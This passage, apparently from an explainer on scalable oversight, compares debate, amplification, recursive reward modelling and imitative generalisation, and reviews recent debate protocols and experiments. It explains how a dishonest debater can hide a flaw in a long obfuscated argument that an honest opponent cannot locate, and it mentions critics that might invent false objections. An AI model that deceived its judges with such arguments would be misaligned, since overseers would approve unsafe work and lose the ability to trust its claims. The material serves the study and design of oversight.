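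Irving and colleagues suggest combining these strengths by training amplification's questioner to expose inconsistencies. They came up with debate while trying to understand amplification and regard the two as roughly equivalent. Barnes also described them as closely related in an AXRP interview.

### Why imitative generalisation needs a partner

A debate has to end with a statement the judge can check. If the bridge debate ends with a claim about how many lorries the plate can survive, the judge can check it against a published test result. But if the only evidence is a network trained on 40,000 inspection records, one debater might quote the network's prediction, the other might call it unreliable, and the judge would have no way to tell who is right.

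Imitative generalisation would give the other methods better premises by turning what can be learned from the records into claims that people can weigh. Debaters could quote these claims. In amplification, copies of the model could use them to answer the engineer's smaller questions. In recursive reward modelling, they could help an assistant explain its report.

Imitative generalisation also needs amplification or debate because a handbook that captured everything in the records might be too long to read. Either method could pick out the entries that matter for this bridge, as with the library that Christiano proposed.

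Judging whether the whole handbook is plausible would still be difficult, because a contradiction can involve too many entries to show to a person. Even if the methods worked together as intended, people could still miss a fact if they and the model had no shared concept for it.

### What ideal players could achieve

Irving and colleagues compare methods by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm and asking which problems it can settle with help from perfect players. Alone, the algorithm can settle only problems it can solve quickly. If one model proposes an answer, the algorithm can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Each further reply lets it settle problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. These levels follow the same alternating formulas that describe recursive reward modelling.

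If the number of statements can grow with the size of the problem, debate can solve any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a game of Go with perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. The judge only has to watch one perfectly played game and count the score.

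Amplification reaches PSPACE too, because splitting a question repeatedly also defines that class. Recursive reward modelling with a fixed number of layers reaches a fixed level below PSPACE, and would reach PSPACE if the number of layers could grow with the problem. Imitative generalisation doesn't fit this scale well because it draws conclusions from data. Its reach depends partly on the method people use to read z.

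Methods that reach the same complexity class can still need very different numbers of steps. To find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, debate needs only two statements if the judge can compare any two places. Alice names the best, and Bob loses because he can't name a better one. Amplification has to compare the destinations in pairs, then keep comparing the winners in pairs, which takes ten levels. Training amplification's questioner as an opponent would remove this difference.

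Debaters can also exploit vague words. A designer might claim that every load is "within limits" and decide later whether that means the legal limit or the breaking point. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the opponent question a copy of the designer's model from earlier in the debate, whose answers can't depend on which meaning turns out to be convenient later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that this expands the class of problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read.

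All these results assume players with unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano, who had been running practice debates between people, called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a flaw somewhere, without knowing where it is. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but has to find the flaw to win.

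For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no practical way to find the two factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor.

Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that part into ten again. Each round fixes about one more digit of the smaller factor, so Bob has to guess correctly about 300 times in a row. His chance of winning is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

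The judge could run the quick test in this case, but most questions have no such test. If Bob says only that a bridge's 10,000 calculations contain a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell whether he is right or bluffing. A judge who believes him will reject sound designs too, while one who demands to see the mistake will approve unsafe designs.

The problem also affects the other methods that split up work. In amplification, an engineer could divide the range into ten parts and ask a separate copy of the model whether a factor lies in each one. Each copy could reasonably answer "probably not", since the chance is only 10%. If the engineer treats these answers as certain, they will wrongly conclude that the range contains no factor. In recursive reward modelling, a critic might strongly suspect a mistake but be unable to give the evaluator anything to check.

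*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It treats obfuscated arguments as the main way that debate could fail to reach the same result as examining the whole argument, and it calls for a proof that the debate rules avoid this failure.

One way to avoid it is to make the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. But someone has to produce the full argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, even though the judge would check very little of the documentation.

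### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. Alice earns more on average when Bob thinks her answer is more likely.
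2. Alice splits the claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, alone and together.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice also earns rewards along the way for showing that Bob's estimates are inconsistent, and at the end for showing that the person disagrees with him. Leaving out a factor that sets the stakes for each round, the final reward is

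reward = d × (answer − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, and the answer is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. d is 1 if Alice said "too low", 0 if she said "about right" and −1 if she said "too high".

In the prime-number example, Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true, but says one must be false. Suppose a person could settle whichever claim Alice picked. If she picks at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she gains nothing on average. She could do better only by finding the false claim, which would expose her own mistake. Bob also gives the original claim almost no chance of being true, so Alice does better by admitting that the number isn't prime.

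Bob could try to cheat by giving low probabilities to true claims. The protocol discourages this by raising the stakes each round and ending with a person's judgement. An honest Alice can keep saying that Bob's estimates are too low, and her gain when he is proved wrong outweighs her earlier losses.

The guarantee that an honest Alice can win depends on several assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller question her argument uses, and the person's judgements at the end must be correct. The argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the smaller claims create only a limited doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

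probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If ten claims must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 1% chance of error in each claim could leave up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong. If three checks all pass and any two would have been enough, ρ is 1.5.

Bob is protected against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable. But the protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this error because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. A town using the protocol might turn down a safe bridge because its designer couldn't offer enough independent evidence.

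Bob could also need a lot of computation. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, so the training signal would be very weak.

The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy may have to be tailored to Alice's. The original theorem's definition of stability also contained an error, which a revised version corrected in July 2026.

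### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kind of problem. After Alice splits a claim into smaller ones, Bob can show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

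Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies on a drug support it, when most don't. Then at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support don't support the drug, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching a lie if he picks one of the studies she counts at random. To win the debate, he has to pick a false claim at every level. If his chance at each level is at least 1/ρ, his chance over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. Repeating the debate about ρ^d times should catch Alice once on average.

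| Alice's argument | ρ | Debates needed with five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks pass, and any two would be enough | 1.5 | About 8 |
| Two thirds of studies agree, and a majority is enough | 4 | About 1,000 |
| Ten claims must all be true | 10 | 100,000 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | About 310 million |

Under these rules, honesty is guaranteed to be each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box, meaning that they use people's answers without assuming anything about how those answers relate to each other. Handling more fragile arguments therefore requires learning something about the structure of human judgement.

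Sometimes a debater can replace a fragile argument with a stable one. Alice's claim that no part of a range contains a factor is fragile because a single factor would make it false. If her number is prime, she can instead say that it passes most possible versions of the Miller-Rabin test. A prime passes all of them, while an odd number that isn't prime passes at most a quarter. This argument has a ρ of only about 2. For a bridge, the equivalent might be to supplement a single chain of calculations with load tests and a comparison with similar bridges, although such evidence may not be available.

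### What experiments with debate have found

Most experiments have used AI judges and compared debate with consultancy, where one model argues for an answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the earlier results as mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

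Debaters can help a judge who can't see a text just by quoting it. In recursive reward modelling, an evaluator who already has the whole design for a bridge needs help checking it, which is harder to provide.

Elasky and colleagues therefore let the judge see everything. A strong model answered a question, and a critic decided whether to agree. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, only the model that gave the answer argued. The questions came from 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers.

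The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Debating model | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
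| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The last two changes could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the improvement in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained clear. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers, and the error rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for it.

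Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge often didn't check them. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it verified the answer in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

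They also compared full debate with a single critique. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did about as well as judges who also saw the rebuttals. In the three pairs where debate helped, the two formats led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. When people use AI help only to label answers, one independent critique therefore seems to give most of the benefit of a full debate with less effort.

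This result doesn't show whether training models to debate is worthwhile. The models followed prompts and had not been trained to win, so the differences between a debater's incentives and a critic's had little chance to affect their behaviour. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, especially on the logic puzzles, so rebuttals had few false objections to correct. A critic trained to win might invent more false objections, which could make rebuttals more useful.

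The judges were also AI models, and every question had an answer that a program could check. A person judging a bridge design might find a rebuttal more helpful or more confusing than these judges did.

### Comparisons that are still missing

The experiment by Elasky and colleagues comes closest to comparing two of the four methods, since a single critique resembles one layer of recursive reward modelling. It measured how well judges labelled answers, so it doesn't show which method would train a better model.

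The other experiments each tested one method, or part of one, against a different baseline. None compared amplification with debate, or compared either method with recursive reward modelling over several layers. None compared imitative generalisation with any of the other three methods, or tested whether amplification or debate helps people read and weigh a long z.
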